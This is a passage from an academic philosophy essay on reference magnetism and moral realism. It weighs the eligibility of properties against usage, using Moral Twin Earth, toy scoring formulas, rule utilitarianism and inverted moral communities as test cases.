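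Even if the definitions could be found, judging eligibility by their length would favour moral theories that can be stated briefly, such as utilitarianism. "Produces the most happiness" has a fairly short definition in psychological terms, while a theory that recognises separate duties to keep promises, repay kindness and make amends needs a longer one. Brevity may well be a virtue in a moral theory, but it is odd for it to help determine what the word "wrong" refers to before anyone has considered whether the theory is plausible.

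### Degrees of eliteness with nothing behind them

Dunaway and McPherson go further and treat degrees of eliteness as basic. Dunaway (2013), in *Realism and Fundamentality in Ethics and Elsewhere*, had already argued that one property can be more fundamental than another without either being perfectly fundamental, and that this relation can't easily be defined in terms of perfect fundamentality. This fits how people judge the cases. Philosophers were confident that green is more elite than grue, and being human more elite than some scrambled counterpart, long before anyone had compared definitions. If no definition in terms of physics is required, wrongness could be highly elite however long such a definition would be.

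But knowing only which properties are more elite than others doesn't always let us rank whole interpretations, as Williams shows with a case that resembles a voting paradox. Three interpretations, A, B and C, assign different properties to the words "rock", "tree" and "human". In the table, 1 marks the most elite of the three properties assigned to a word.

| Word | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
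| "tree" | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| "human" | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose interpretation A assigns more eligible properties than B to "rock" and "human", B does better than C on "rock" and "tree", and C does better than A on "tree" and "human". Each interpretation loses to another on two of the three words, so none is the most eligible. Lewis could rank them by adding up the lengths of the definitions of the properties they assign. Someone who takes eliteness as basic has no lengths to add. She would need a numerical scale, both here and to weigh eligibility against use, and that is a lot to assume without explanation. The same problem could arise with "wrong", "cruel" and "unjust". A moral realist can't avoid it by considering "wrong" alone, because people accept some claims that connect the three words.

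Dunaway and McPherson hold that we learn which properties are elite from any credible discipline. Biologists explain a good deal by sorting animals into species, which is evidence that being a rabbit is elite. If ethics is also a credible discipline, the properties in the best moral theory are probably elite too. On this approach, a realist can rate a moral property highly without being able to say anything about particles.

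### Eligibility relative to a discipline

Sayre-McCord's moral kinds might give the same result more directly, if they attract reference as the kinds of natural science do. Dunaway objects that Sayre-McCord never says what moral and natural kinds have in common that would make both easy to refer to, and calling them both "kinds" doesn't explain it.

Van Roojen does better on this point, because on his account both are elite in Lewis's sense. As Dunaway describes the account, what a community's word refers to depends partly on what would maximise its users' knowledge. Many properties tie by this measure, including, perhaps, one that covers every wrong act except a single act about which nobody will ever form a belief. The word then refers to wrongness because wrongness is more elite than the others. But van Roojen makes eligibility relative to a discipline, so ethicists' and chemists' classifications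 can each be elite by the standards of their own subject. The twins' word "good" refers to the nearby property that is most eligible by the standards of ethics.

Schroeter and Schroeter object that this is circular. Before we apply the standards of ethics to the twins' word, we need to know that the twins are doing ethics and not a similar subject. An enquiry is presumably ethical because it is about right and wrong, but we were trying to find out whether the twins are talking about right and wrong. In *Normative realism* they conclude more generally that it is harder than many realists have supposed to explain co-reference without assuming that people's judgments would ideally converge.

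Van Roojen could try to break the circle by identifying the discipline through its normative role. This includes the twins and excludes the exercise enthusiasts, but it also includes the Honor Code people, whose learned men presumably have views about which distinctions matter most in their subject. If eligibility is relative to the discipline as each community practises it, the honour property may be the magnet for "wrong" among the Honor Code people and the Kantian property the magnet among us. The two communities would then refer to different properties, which magnets were supposed to prevent. If eligibility is relative to the discipline as it ought to be practised, we need a way to decide who is practising it properly.

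Williams uses an extreme case to show what can go wrong if we simply measure eligibility relative to ourselves. Suppose we measured the length of definitions in English instead of in the austere language, so that any property with a one-word English name was highly eligible. Suppose also that French speakers apply "vert" to nearly the same things as we call "green", but shifted slightly towards blue. Surely "vert" refers to a slightly bluer colour. On the English measure, it would refer to green, and the French would make many small mistakes simply because English has no word for their colour. People in an alien environment would be even worse off, since English might have no words for anything around them. A realist who rated the twins' candidates by the standards of moral philosophy on Earth would treat the twins much as this measure treats the French. Horgan and Timmons called that chauvinism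 when they found it in Boyd.

### Whether moral philosophers can vouch for their own properties

Suppose a metaphysician proved that the consequentialist property on Earth is far more elite than the deontological one on Moral Twin Earth. If reference magnetism is strong enough to override the difference in usage, "wrong" refers to the consequentialist property on both planets, and someone who breaks a promise and makes people happier as a result does nothing wrong. The metaphysician would have settled a moral dispute without giving any moral reasons. Many philosophers would object to this because they believe ethics is autonomous, meaning that moral conclusions need the support of moral reasons.

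Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, quotes an example of Eklund's that illustrates the complaint. Two communities apply the word "tasty" to different foods. One community's word happens to pick out a more elite property, say because its members like whatever contains a certain chemical element. No one would conclude that these people have better taste. It is hard to see why the same kind of fact should make one community's moral opinions better than another's.

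Dunaway and McPherson's view allows the reply that, if we learn which moral properties are elite by doing ethics, metaphysicians have no independent way to prove which ones are. We first decide on moral grounds which theory of wrongness is best, and then infer that the property it describes is elite. This keeps ethics autonomous, but only because moral philosophers themselves judge whether the properties in their theories are elite.

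That isn't absurd in itself, since physicists vouch for charge and there is no higher authority to consult. But physicists also make predictions that people outside physics can check. Mathematicians may be a fairer comparison because, like moral philosophers, they don't run experiments, though they nearly always end up agreeing about whether a proof works. Moral philosophers agree much less, and least of all in the cases for which realists want magnets. Earth's philosophers would vouch for the consequentialist property and the twins' philosophers for the deontological one, and each group could offer the same sort of evidence. One property may still be more elite, and one group may be right about which it is. But the Earthlings would be relying on a discipline whose credibility is in doubt precisely because the twins practise it and reach different results.

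A dilemma that Clarke-Doane poses for another purpose makes rating properties harder still. Clarke-Doane is willing to grant that magnetism makes everyone's "ought" refer to the same property, but argues that this would still not tell anybody what to do. If eliteness is not normative, it has no bearing on the decision. If it is normative, the twins have a counterpart of it that favors their property, and one must still decide which of the two to consult. The second half of the dilemma applies to ratings as well. If moral philosophers call a property elite because it matters morally, the twins can call theirs elite because it matters by their own standards, and each group gets back the answer it started with. A theory of reference needs both groups to be estimating the same thing. That requires evidence of eliteness that doesn't consist in moral importance, such as a property's contribution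 to explaining something besides our own moral verdicts.

In the Honor Code case, this evidence seems to favour the honour property over the Kantian property. Nearly everyone except a strict counter of connectives would agree that both are more elite than versions of them with a freakish exception. But anthropologists and historians explain feuds and marriages by what people think brings disgrace, which gives the honour property some support from outside ethics, and more if elite properties are common. It is hard to think of anything outside ethics that we explain by whether acts violate the categorical imperative. If Kant was right, the Kantian property may well be much more elite than the honour property, and the diehards' word may refer to it. But someone who doubts Kant has so far no reason to accept that rating, and anyone who uses it to show what the diehards are talking about is relying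 on a moral theory that the diehards reject.

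## Weighing eligibility against use

Suppose Kant was right and the Kantian property is much more elite than the honour property. The diehards' use of "wrong" still fits the honour property better, so what their word refers to depends on how much weight eliteness has relative to fit. Philosophers who believe in reference magnets disagree about this.

### Three grades of magnetism

In *Reference Magnetism*, Schwarz distinguishes three grades of the thesis. On weak magnetism, eligibility matters only when use leaves a word undecided between several candidates, in which case the word refers to the most eligible of them. On intermediate magnetism, the word refers to whichever candidate best balances eligibility and fit with use, even if another fits better. On strong magnetism, the word always refers to the most eligible candidate, and use only breaks ties between equally eligible ones.

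Lewis described a tie that weak magnetism would break. Around any cat there are countless lumps of matter, differing by a hair or a few atoms, that deserve the name "cat" equally well. Lewis wrote in a footnote that some things are by nature more eligible to be referred to, and that if we do nothing to favour a less eligible one, "the more eligible wins by default". Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, considers this footnote the strongest evidence that Lewis accepted reference magnetism after all. But the more eligible candidate could win by default and still lose when use favours another.

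If eligibility only breaks ties between candidates that fit usage equally well, it doesn't help with Moral Twin Earth, because the twins' usage fits the deontological property better. Schwarz makes the same point about Weatherson and the metaphysician Theodore Sider, who both appeal to reference magnets to explain how people can mean the same thing by a word they use differently.

Strong magnetism has absurd results. Suppose red is so eligible that every colour word refers to it. Then somebody who says "that book is blue" says that the book is red. Yet she believes it is blue, her hearer comes to believe it is blue, and anyone who saw that it was red would correct her. Schwarz asks what sense it makes to say that she has communicated something about red. So the realist needs intermediate magnetism, and an account of how it balances eligibility against use.

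### The override condition

Dunaway and McPherson give a toy theory of the balance. Each candidate gets one number for its fit with use and another for its eligibility, and the word refers to the candidate with the highest total. To make the weight of eligibility explicit, let F(P) be how well a property P fits the use of a word, on a scale from 0 to 1, let E(P) be its eligibility, and let w be the weight. The word refers to the candidate with the highest value of

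F(P) + w × E(P).

Let M be a magnet and R the rival that best fits the community's use. M beats R if

F(M) + w × E(M) > F(R) + w × E(R),

which we can rearrange as

w × (E(M) − E(R)) > F(R) − F(M).

The right-hand side is the usage gap, so an override occurs when the magnet's eligibility advantage, multiplied by the weight w, exceeds it. Weak magnetism corresponds to a tiny w, with eligibility doing little more than breaking ties, while on strong magnetism w is so large that use hardly matters except between equally eligible candidates.

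As an illustration, if the Kantian property has an eligibility of 0.9, the honour property has 0.4, and w is 0.5, the magnet overrides any gap below 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. In the made-up scores used earlier for the diehards, the gap was 26 points out of 100 with normative role included and 40 without it. Their "wrong" therefore still refers to the honour property in both cases, though in the first the gap exceeds the threshold by only 0.01.

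If a community condemns most of what we praise, with a usage gap of 0.8, w has to be above 1.6 to override that gap. But w is the weight of eligibility for every word, since Dunaway and McPherson want one theory of reference and not a special one for ethics. Suppose w is 1.7. "Dinner" refers to the main meal of the day, which is not a very elite property, so its eligibility might be 0.2. Suppose also that physiologists discover an important change in the body whenever someone eats more than a certain amount at one sitting, and that eating that much has an eligibility of 0.6. Many big breakfasts would qualify and many light suppers wouldn't, so the usage gap is 0.5. The weighted difference in eligibility is 1.7 × 0.4, or 0.68, which exceeds the gap, so "dinner" would refer to eating that much. People who called a light supper "dinner" would have been saying something false.

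The realist could leave w at 0.5 and make the moral property more elite instead. If its eligibility is 2.1, it overrides gaps of up to 0.85, and "dinner" keeps its referent because no property near it has become more elite. But the moral property is also near the referents of other words, such as "polite", since most polite acts are also morally right. Suppose politeness has an eligibility of 0.3 and fits the use of "polite" better than moral rightness does by 0.6. The table shows the largest gap that the more elite property could override in each case.

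| Word | Usage gap | Limit if w = 0.5 | Limit if w = 1.7 | Limit if w = 0.5 and the moral property has 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diehards' "wrong" | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "Wrong" among people who condemn what we praise | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "Dinner" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| "Polite" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.02 | 0.90 |

In the last column "dinner" keeps its ordinary referent, but "polite" now means morally right.

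### "Polite but wrong"

An obvious reply is that English speakers accept sentences that would be contradictory if "polite" meant morally right, such as "It was polite but wrong to laugh at the boss's cruel joke." Such sentences make moral rightness a worse fit for "polite", and perhaps 0.6 was too low an estimate of the gap.

On the toy theory, however, such sentences only add to the gap, which can't exceed 1 because fit runs from 0 to 1. A sufficiently elite property can therefore override any gap. With w at 0.5, a moral property with an eligibility of 2.4 would override every possible use of "polite", including one in which people called an act polite only when they thought it wrong.

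A better reply relies on interpreting the whole language at once. Speakers contrast "polite" with "right" so often that we might refuse to assign the two words the same property. If only one of them can refer to the magnet, it should be "right", which fits the magnet better. This keeps "polite" from referring to the magnet in English, but not the equivalent word in a language that has a word for good manners and no separate moral word. The reply could also exclude words that the realist wants to refer to the magnet. Suppose the diehards call some acts "unfair but not wrong", and their word "unfair" fits the Kantian property better than their word "wrong" does. Then "unfair" would refer to the Kantian property, and "wrong" would be free to refer to the honour property.

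We could also give up adding the scores. Weatherson describes the rough idea behind the usual reading of Lewis as being that a predicate means the most natural property that is more or less consistent with its usage. On this version, fit has a pass mark, and eligibility decides between the candidates that pass. If the pass mark is 0.5, a property that fits "polite" to degree 0.35 fails however elite it is, so there is a firm limit on how much usage eligibility can override. But a property that fits a word to degree 0.51 beats one that fits it perfectly if it is even slightly more elite, so a great many ordinary words would refer to more elite properties that fit their usage less well. The pass mark also needs a justification, just as the weight did.

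### A ranking without a scale

These calculations assume that eliteness can be measured numerically. Dunaway and McPherson, who treat degrees of eliteness as basic, admit that their account ranks properties without measuring how far apart they are. If the Kantian property ranks above the honour property, their scores could be 0.9 and 0.4, or 0.41 and 0.40. If w is 0.5, the magnet overrides gaps of up to 0.25 with the first pair of scores but only up to 0.005 with the second. Without a scale for eliteness, both the weight and the amount of divergent usage that the magnet can override are undefined.

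Weak and strong magnetism don't have this problem, because they require only a ranking of candidates by how elite they are. On weak magnetism the ranking breaks ties, and on strong magnetism the most elite candidate always wins. But the realist needs to trade eligibility off against use, which requires knowing how much more elite one candidate is than another.

We could get a scale by working backwards from words whose referents we are sure about, much as an economist infers how much a commuter values her time from what she will pay for a faster train. Suppose one of two candidate referents is more elite but fits usage less well. If the word refers to that candidate, its advantage in eliteness times the weight given to eliteness must be greater than the gap in fit. If the word refers to the other candidate, the product must be smaller than the gap. Enough such cases would confine the product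 to a narrow range. To apply the result to "wrong", we would also have to judge that the Kantian property is more elite than the honour property by about as much as the more elite candidates exceeded their rivals in the other cases.

### Gold, solid tables and chess

Explaining why "gold" refers to gold seems to require giving eligibility some weight against use. Mokriski (2020), in *The Eligibility of Rule Utilitarianism*, borrows from Sider the observation that the property of being either gold or fool's gold may fit our usage better than the property of being gold, presumably because people often mistake one for the other.

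But imagine a guild of costume makers who know the difference between gold and fool's gold, and coin the word "goldite" for both because either looks fine on stage. "Goldite" surely doesn't refer to gold alone. Yet "gold" and "goldite" have the same two candidate referents, with the same difference in eliteness, and we can suppose that people apply both words to exactly the same lumps. As with the villagers who shout "tiger!", the words differ in what people take back. A miner who called fool's gold "gold" corrects himself when the assayer reports, while a costume maker who called it "goldite" has made no mistake. So gold probably fits the use of "gold" better than the mixed property does, and eliteness hasn't overridden use.

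Turner gives a similar case in *Experimental Philosophy, Conceptual Analysis, and Metasemantics*. People think of solid things as having no empty space inside them. Yet when physicists said that tables and rocks are mostly empty space, hardly anyone concluded that tables aren't solid. Turner explains this by imagining an ideal interpreter, who knows everything about us except what our thoughts mean and tries to interpret us as largely rational and right. If she made our belief that solid things have no gaps come out true, we would be wrong about tables, rocks and countless other things we call solid, so she interprets us as wrong about the gaps instead.

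Turner's interpreter weighs beliefs by how central they are rather than simply counting them. If she must choose between "what is known is true" and "what is known is believed", she keeps the first. She also considers what people would retract if they were better informed. So eligibility seems to override use in the case of "solid" only if we equate the word's use with its usual definition. The ordinary referent best fits the word's use as a whole, and the case is consistent with giving eligibility no weight.

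Chess puts an upper limit on the weight given to eliteness. Under the *en passant* rule, a pawn that has just advanced two squares can sometimes be captured as if it had advanced only one. Suppose that being legal under the rules without this exception is the more elite property because those rules are shorter. The exception comes up in few positions, so the two properties apply to nearly the same moves. Even so, nobody would say that "legal chess move" refers to the simpler property and that grandmasters' *en passant* captures have been illegal. If the two properties differ by 0.02 in how well they fit usage, the weight times their difference in eliteness must be below 0.02.

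A defender of reference magnetism could answer that the gap is much larger, because players defer to the rulebook and would correct anyone who denied the exception. That seems right, but the diehards also defer to their elders and correct one another about honour. To treat "wrong" differently from "legal chess move", the realist has to say that people make the rules of chess but not those of morality. A moral realist believes this, but someone who thinks that societies invent their moralities will expect "wrong" to behave like "legal chess move".

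### "Knowledge" and "there is"

Philosophers have also used magnets to defend surprising conclusions about non-moral words. Mokriski reports that Weatherson defends the old theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which most philosophers gave up because of examples Edmund Gettier published in 1963. In a familiar example of the same sort, a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and concludes that it is noon. It is noon, and she has every reason to trust the clock, but people are reluctant to say that she knows the time. Weatherson's defense is that justified true belief may be so much more natural than its rivals that "knowledge" refers to it. If so, she does know the time, and people who deny it are mistaken.

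The theory that knowledge is justified true belief matches most of what people say about knowledge, since cases like the stopped clock that happens to be right are rare. So Weatherson needs eligibility to override only a modest gap between the theory and usage. Many philosophers think that even this is too much, and that the clock example refutes the theory. Eligibility carries little weight if they are right, and even if Weatherson is right it could carry little weight, far less than it would need to correct a community that condemned most of what we praise.

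Sider's case requires much more of reference magnetism. Some metaphysicians say there are no tables, only particles arranged in the shape of tables. Eli Hirsch regards many such disputes as verbal. His test, as Mokriski explains it, is to imagine two communities, each of which talks as one of the disputants does. If the communities would mean different things by their words, the dispute is verbal. A community that says "there is a table in the kitchen" whenever particles are arranged in that shape would presumably be saying something true. Sider answers that existence may be a highly elite matter, in which case both communities mean the same thing by "there is" and one of them is wrong.

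If the metaphysicians who deny that there are tables are right about what "there is" refers to, nearly everything people say about furniture is false. Such a large gap between use and reference resembles the one a moral realist faces with a community whose moral views are abhorrent, so a magnet strong enough to override use in the first case would be strong enough for her purposes. But we can't use "there is" to decide how much weight eligibility has against use, because the people who doubt that magnets are so strong also doubt Sider's conclusion about "there is". The words whose referents everybody agrees about, such as "goldite" and "legal chess move", set upper limits on that weight but no lower limit.

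### Rule utilitarianism as a compromise

Mokriski applies the trade-off to ethics by comparing three theories of what "morally permissible" refers to. On act utilitarianism, an act is permissible if no alternative would produce more well-being. On W. D. Ross's pluralism, we have many separate duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, and must judge in each case which matters more. On rule utilitarianism, an act is permissible if it complies with the rules that would be expected to produce the most well-being if people generally internalized them.

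Most people would agree that there are things we may not do even to promote the good, that there is a limit to how much good we must do, that some things besides well-being are worth promoting for their own sake, that we may favour the people closest to us, and that it matters who gets the benefits. Act utilitarians have to reject all five claims, which makes their property a poor fit for our use of "permissible". Pluralists accept them, but each claim lengthens their definition. It needs a list of forbidden kinds of act, each with its own exceptions, a figure for how much good is enough, a weight for each kind of good, a degree of priority for friends and relatives, and further weights for the deserving and the badly off. Since the figures could all have been slightly different, Mokriski regards the resulting property as arbitrary as well as complicated, and therefore as very unnatural.

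Rule utilitarians can hold that the best rules contain prohibitions, leave people some freedom and let them look after their own children, without lengthening a definition that mentions only rules and well-being. Facts about human beings determine which rules are best. People who feel free to break promises lose one another's trust. A rule requiring everyone to give until giving did no more good would take enormous effort to teach, and people would constantly fail to follow it.

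Mokriski gives no numbers, but some invented ones make the structure clear.

| Theory | Fit with common usage | Eligibility | Total if w = 0.1 | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 1.30 | 3.10 |
| Rule utilitarianism | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.55 | 3.05 |
| Rossian pluralism | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 1.55 |

On these figures the pluralist's property wins if w is below about 0.27, the act utilitarian's wins if w is above about 2.67, and the rule utilitarian's wins in between. So Mokriski's comparison cannot tell us what the weight is. A philosopher needs a view about the weight before she can say which of the three theories it supports. (Mokriski claims only that rule utilitarianism strikes a good balance, and allows that theories outside the comparison may do as well.)

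Someone might object that rule utilitarianism fits our usage less well than it seems to, because the best rules might permit torture if human nature were different. Mokriski answers that typical cases count for more than far-fetched ones in determining reference, so bad results in remote worlds barely weaken the theory's fit. The same principle would help Weatherson with the stopped clock. But a belief about a far-fetched case can be central in Turner's sense. Somebody who insists that torture for fun would be wrong even if everyone enjoyed watching it may be less willing to give up that belief than any verdict about library fines. It's hard to see why her use of "wrong" should count for less in that case just because it is unusual.

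Mokriski also concedes that a community of committed act utilitarians may refer to the act utilitarian's property, because that property best balances fit and eligibility for them. On Mokriski's assumptions it must, since it fits their usage best and is also the most eligible of the three. No weight given to eligibility could make their word refer to the rule utilitarian's property instead. Giving eligibility enough weight would restore co-reference, but only by making the rest of us refer to the act utilitarian's property too.

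Mokriski calls these people an exception and thinks it is enough for magnets to secure co-reference among communities whose morality is roughly common sense. However, the twins in Mokriski's own summary of Moral Twin Earth are committed consequentialists, so the exception may include the very people for whom realists wanted magnets. One way out, which Mokriski suggests in a note, is that the act utilitarian's property may be unable to guide action as "permissible" is supposed to, in which case it isn't a candidate referent at all. The word's normative role, rather than eligibility, would then exclude the property.

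Mokriski thinks giving eligibility very little weight also has drawbacks. If a community is split over a prohibition, there might be no fact about whether the act is permissible. An argument with outsiders whose convictions differed slightly from ours might be merely verbal. Realists will dislike both results, but that is not independent evidence that eligibility has a high weight.

### Giving eligibility no weight of its own

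If every agreed case is compatible with an arbitrarily small weight, the weight may be zero. Schwarz has argued for this in several places, including *Against magnetism*, which argues that Lewis's actual account of language gives good reasons to reject the view commonly attributed to him.

Schwarz argues that the usual motive for bringing in eligibility supports using it only as a tie-breaker. That motive, as Williams explains it, is that use alone leaves too many interpretations open. Eligibility may then be needed to separate candidates that fit use equally well, but it doesn't follow that a candidate that fits worse can ever win. Schwarz also doubts that many ties remain once we have described use fully, and sees little harm in leaving those unbroken. On this view, our language obviously has a fairly determinate interpretation, but the idea that it has a perfectly determinate one is only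 a prejudice among philosophers.

Another argument is that magnets would give words secret meanings. Schwarz imagines introducing the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members of the administration form a far more natural class by themselves, so on intermediate magnetism "poiu" might mean only them, without anyone, including the person who introduced it, ever finding out. But Schwarz thinks the point of a theory of meaning is to explain how people use sentences to tell one another things. On this view, if everyone in a community uses a sentence to convey something, and expects everyone else to do the same, the sentence can't secretly mean something else. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, also finds little reason to believe radically externalist versions of magnetism, on which factors in the world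 fix what we refer to largely independently of how we think.

A diehard mother tells her son that it would be wrong to let an insult pass. He understands that he would be disgraced, and he goes to fight. If "wrong" refers to the Kantian property, she has said that letting the insult pass would violate the categorical imperative, which neither of them has ever thought about. The realist may compare them to Putnam's Earth speaker of 1750, who hadn't thought about H2O either. The cases differ because the Earth speaker would have stopped calling a glass of XYZ "water" once he had learned some chemistry, while nothing the diehards could learn about the categorical imperative would make them stop calling it "wrong" to let the insult pass.

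Schwarz does not deny that some properties are more natural than others, but offers another explanation of the cases that seem to support reference magnetism. People are said to have called whales "fish" until biologists discovered that this had always been a mistake. If so, that is because speakers already understood that a fish has to resemble other fish in its biology and not just in its looks. Naturalness was one of their requirements for being a fish, like living in water. On this explanation, the requirement is common knowledge and applies only to some words. No one could discover that a man wasn't really a bachelor by finding that he lacked some hidden feature of typical bachelors. The relevant kind of naturalness also varies, since one word may pick out a chemical kind and another a sociological one.

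A reader of Schwarz's post objected that this may amount to magnetism. Perhaps a preference for natural properties is built into language use in general, and so is part of how we use every word. Schwarz agreed that the distinction is subtle and depends on what counts as use, but thought it would be a strange coincidence if people's beliefs about every kind of thing included the belief that it was a natural kind. It would be like believing that everything they had a word for was dangerous.

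If Schwarz is right, a moral word can refer to an elite property even if its speakers often misapply the word, provided that they use it as people use "fish". The revisers seem to use "wrong" this way, since they withdraw it when they learn new facts, and they may well expect wrong acts to share something they haven't yet identified. Their practice of correcting themselves determines how many of their verdicts can be mistaken, and it may be a great many. The diehards have no such practice, at least where honour is concerned, so a realist who wants them to be talking about the Kantian property would have to give eligibility a weight that their use of the word doesn't give it.

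## Communities whose moral judgements are inverted or abhorrent

Philosophers were arguing about communities with repugnant moral views long before anyone proposed reference magnets. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare imagined a missionary among cannibals on a distant island. He and the islanders both use "good" as a general term of praise, but he applies it to meek and gentle people, while they apply it to people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. Hare thought the islanders would know that the missionary was commending people and would find only his choice of people odd.

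Hare argued that "good" is mainly used to commend, using the example of a missionary and islanders who apply the word to different people. If its meaning depended on which people a community applied it to, the missionary's word would mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and the islanders' word would mean "productive of maximum scalps". The missionary could then say that killing was not good, and an islander could say that it was, without the two disagreeing. Hare thought they obviously would be disagreeing. His argument needs the premise, stated in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (Merli 2020), that people who really disagree about morals have to be talking about the same thing.

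Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that two people can disagree while meaning different things by a word, because each may be using the word to advocate a way of using it. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. For example, two doctors who agree about a patient's weight and blood tests may still argue over whether she is "obese", because only patients who count as obese get a certain treatment. The missionary and the islander may likewise be arguing over who should get the encouragement that comes with being called "good". Plunkett and Sundell don't claim that every moral dispute is like this, only that because some could be, we can't quickly infer shared meaning from disagreement. If they are right, our impression that the missionary disagrees with the islanders doesn't show that their words co-refer. But the islander's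 claim about scalps may still be true in his own language, which a realist can't accept.

Plunkett and Sundell also distance themselves, with reason, from the stereotype in Hare's story. Peggy Reeves Sanday of the University of Pennsylvania studied actual cannibal societies and found that complex taboos governed whom their members could eat. Gehorsam reports in *Sampling certain people 'not on' for cannibals* that they mostly ate dead relatives or enemy captives. Eating anyone else, especially just for a meal, was considered the worst antisocial act and was sometimes punishable by death. This isn't direct evidence of how they used moral words, but an outsider who recorded only that they approved of eating people would have greatly overestimated the usage gap.

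### Normatively Inverted Twin Earth

Dunaway and McPherson test reference magnetism on a community more extreme than Hare's. On their Normatively Inverted Twin Earth, people apply "prohibited" to almost everything we call obligatory, and "obligatory" to almost everything we call prohibited. The words otherwise have the same role as ours, so people generally try to do what they call obligatory, and blame themselves and one another for failing. When one of them sees a child drowning in a pond, she says that it is prohibited to rescue him, and she scolds a passer-by who wades in.

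If her word "prohibited" refers to what is really prohibited, she is wrong, and so are nearly all the inverts' moral beliefs. How they apply their moral words would then seem to have no influence on what those words refer to. If "prohibited" refers instead to obligation, the property that best fits how she applies it, then she has said, truly, that rescuing the child is obligatory. We can't contradict her by insisting that rescuing him is obligatory, because that is what she said. Her community would understand morality very well and deliberately do the opposite of what it requires.

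A realist who thinks the inverts are mistaken needs more than strong magnetism. For a magnet to override use, it has to be more eligible than its rival. Here the magnet is obligation, and its rival as the referent of the inverts' word "obligatory" is prohibition. An act is prohibited just when it is obligatory not to do it. On Lewis's measure the two are almost equally eligible, because their definitions differ by a single "not". On other measures, it is hard to see how obligation could mark a real division in the world if prohibition did not. If the two are equally eligible, or nearly so, use decides between them however much weight eligibility gets, and the inverts' "obligatory" refers to prohibition.

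### Whether the inverts have a rival referent

Dunaway and McPherson reply that the case is hard to imagine. It is certainly hard to imagine in detail, because the inverts presumably think it prohibited to feed babies and to tell the truth. Few of them would live to adulthood, and the survivors would have trouble learning a language from people who avoided telling the truth. But even if such a society would soon die out, that doesn't tell us what its words referred to while it lasted. We could also suppose that the inverts often do what they think is prohibited and feel guilty afterwards, which would let the society survive. The difficulty does give us a reason to distrust our intuitions about inverts, which weakens the objection to magnets and, equally, any claim that the inverts are talking about obligation.

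Dunaway and McPherson also say it is not clear that the inverts disagree with us. Elliott and Isserow suggest a possible reason. In their version of Moral Twin Earth, the two communities' moral theories must be similar in which acts they imply are right and in the role they play in social life, and the dispute seems real partly because of this similarity. The inverts' moral theory resembles ours only in its social role.

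Sayre-McCord describes a community whose word "justice" guides action as ours does, but whose members apply it strictly to whatever conforms to their existing rules. Neither the rules nor what conforms to them is even approximately just. In his view, these people are talking about something like social approval. We would still oppose them, but the conflict would be one of attitudes, since we think they should care about justice and they don't.

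Golub replies that the same problem arises for the word "should". If the Honor Code people can deny that they should care about justice, their "should" has to refer to what ours does, but the same moral kind is unlikely to regulate the use of "should" in both communities. If they can't deny it, the two communities conflict only in their attitudes, and Golub thinks that real moral disagreement involves more than that. Golub and Sayre-McCord also report different intuitions. Sayre-McCord thinks that we take others to be talking about rightness only as long as we believe that the right things in the world regulate their use of the word. Golub still has the impression that the Honor Code people are talking about wrongness, even while believing that they respond to entirely the wrong things, but doesn't expect this report to change anyone's mind.

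Some critics go further and deny that there is any real disagreement even on the original Moral Twin Earth. They say that readers who think there is have missed hidden details of the case, or have that impression because they know so little. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* defends the impression against them. Dunaway and McPherson can't easily side with the critics, because they introduced magnets partly to explain that disagreement. They have to trust the intuition about the twins and doubt the one about the inverts, and the obvious difference between the two communities is how much their moral verdicts overlap with ours. If that difference justifies treating the intuitions differently, then overlap matters to co-reference, and a magnet can override only a limited amount of divergence in usage.

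A better reply is that prohibition and obligation differ in structure, since many of a person's options can be prohibited at once but more than one is rarely obligatory. Suppose that somebody by the pond can rescue the child, stay on her towel, walk home or push the child under. Rescuing him is obligatory, so the other three are prohibited. An invert who simply swapped "obligatory" and "prohibited" would call three options obligatory although she could take only one of them. Whatever she did, she would have to blame herself for neglecting two obligations, and the word wouldn't help her decide what to do. To deliberate with the word "obligatory", the inverts have to apply it to a single option, presumably the worst.

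| Option | Our verdict | Words simply exchanged | Inverts who can deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue the child | obligatory | prohibited | prohibited |
| Stay on the towel | prohibited | obligatory | prohibited |
| Walk home | prohibited | obligatory | prohibited |
| Push the child under | prohibited | obligatory | obligatory |

If the inverts' words refer to what ours refer to, two of the four verdicts in the last column are true, those about the towel and walking home. If "obligatory" and "prohibited" exchange referents, two are also true, those about rescuing the child and pushing him under. With ten options, nine of them prohibited, the ordinary interpretation makes eight verdicts true and the exchanged one still makes only two true. So prohibition is a poor fit for the inverts' "obligatory" after all. The agreement is strange, though, since the inverts object to walking home only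 because it leaves the child a chance of surviving.

But another rival remains, the property of being the worst available option. It has the right structure, because usually only one option is the worst, and it fits every verdict in the last column. How elite it is depends on which moral theory is correct. If an act is obligatory when it has the best outcome, the best and worst options are the two ends of one ranking, and neither end seems more elite than the other. If Kant was right, there may be no natural ranking of the ways to violate the categorical imperative, in which case being the worst option would be less elite than being obligatory.

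Dunaway and McPherson's remaining reply is that the links between "ought" and agency, including self-criticism, constrain what the word can refer to. These links do limit how far anyone could invert. An invert who means to push a child into a pond tomorrow has to eat today, remember her plan and stick to it, so she will regard some sensible acts as obligatory, but only as means to the worst result. These judgements don't make her word fit the property of being obligatory any better than it fits the property of being the worst option. The links would exclude the second property if a word could have this role only by referring to something that people have good reason to do. But anyone who believes this is close to accepting referential normativity, the view that a word's role alone fixes its referent, and that view leaves little for eligibility to explain.

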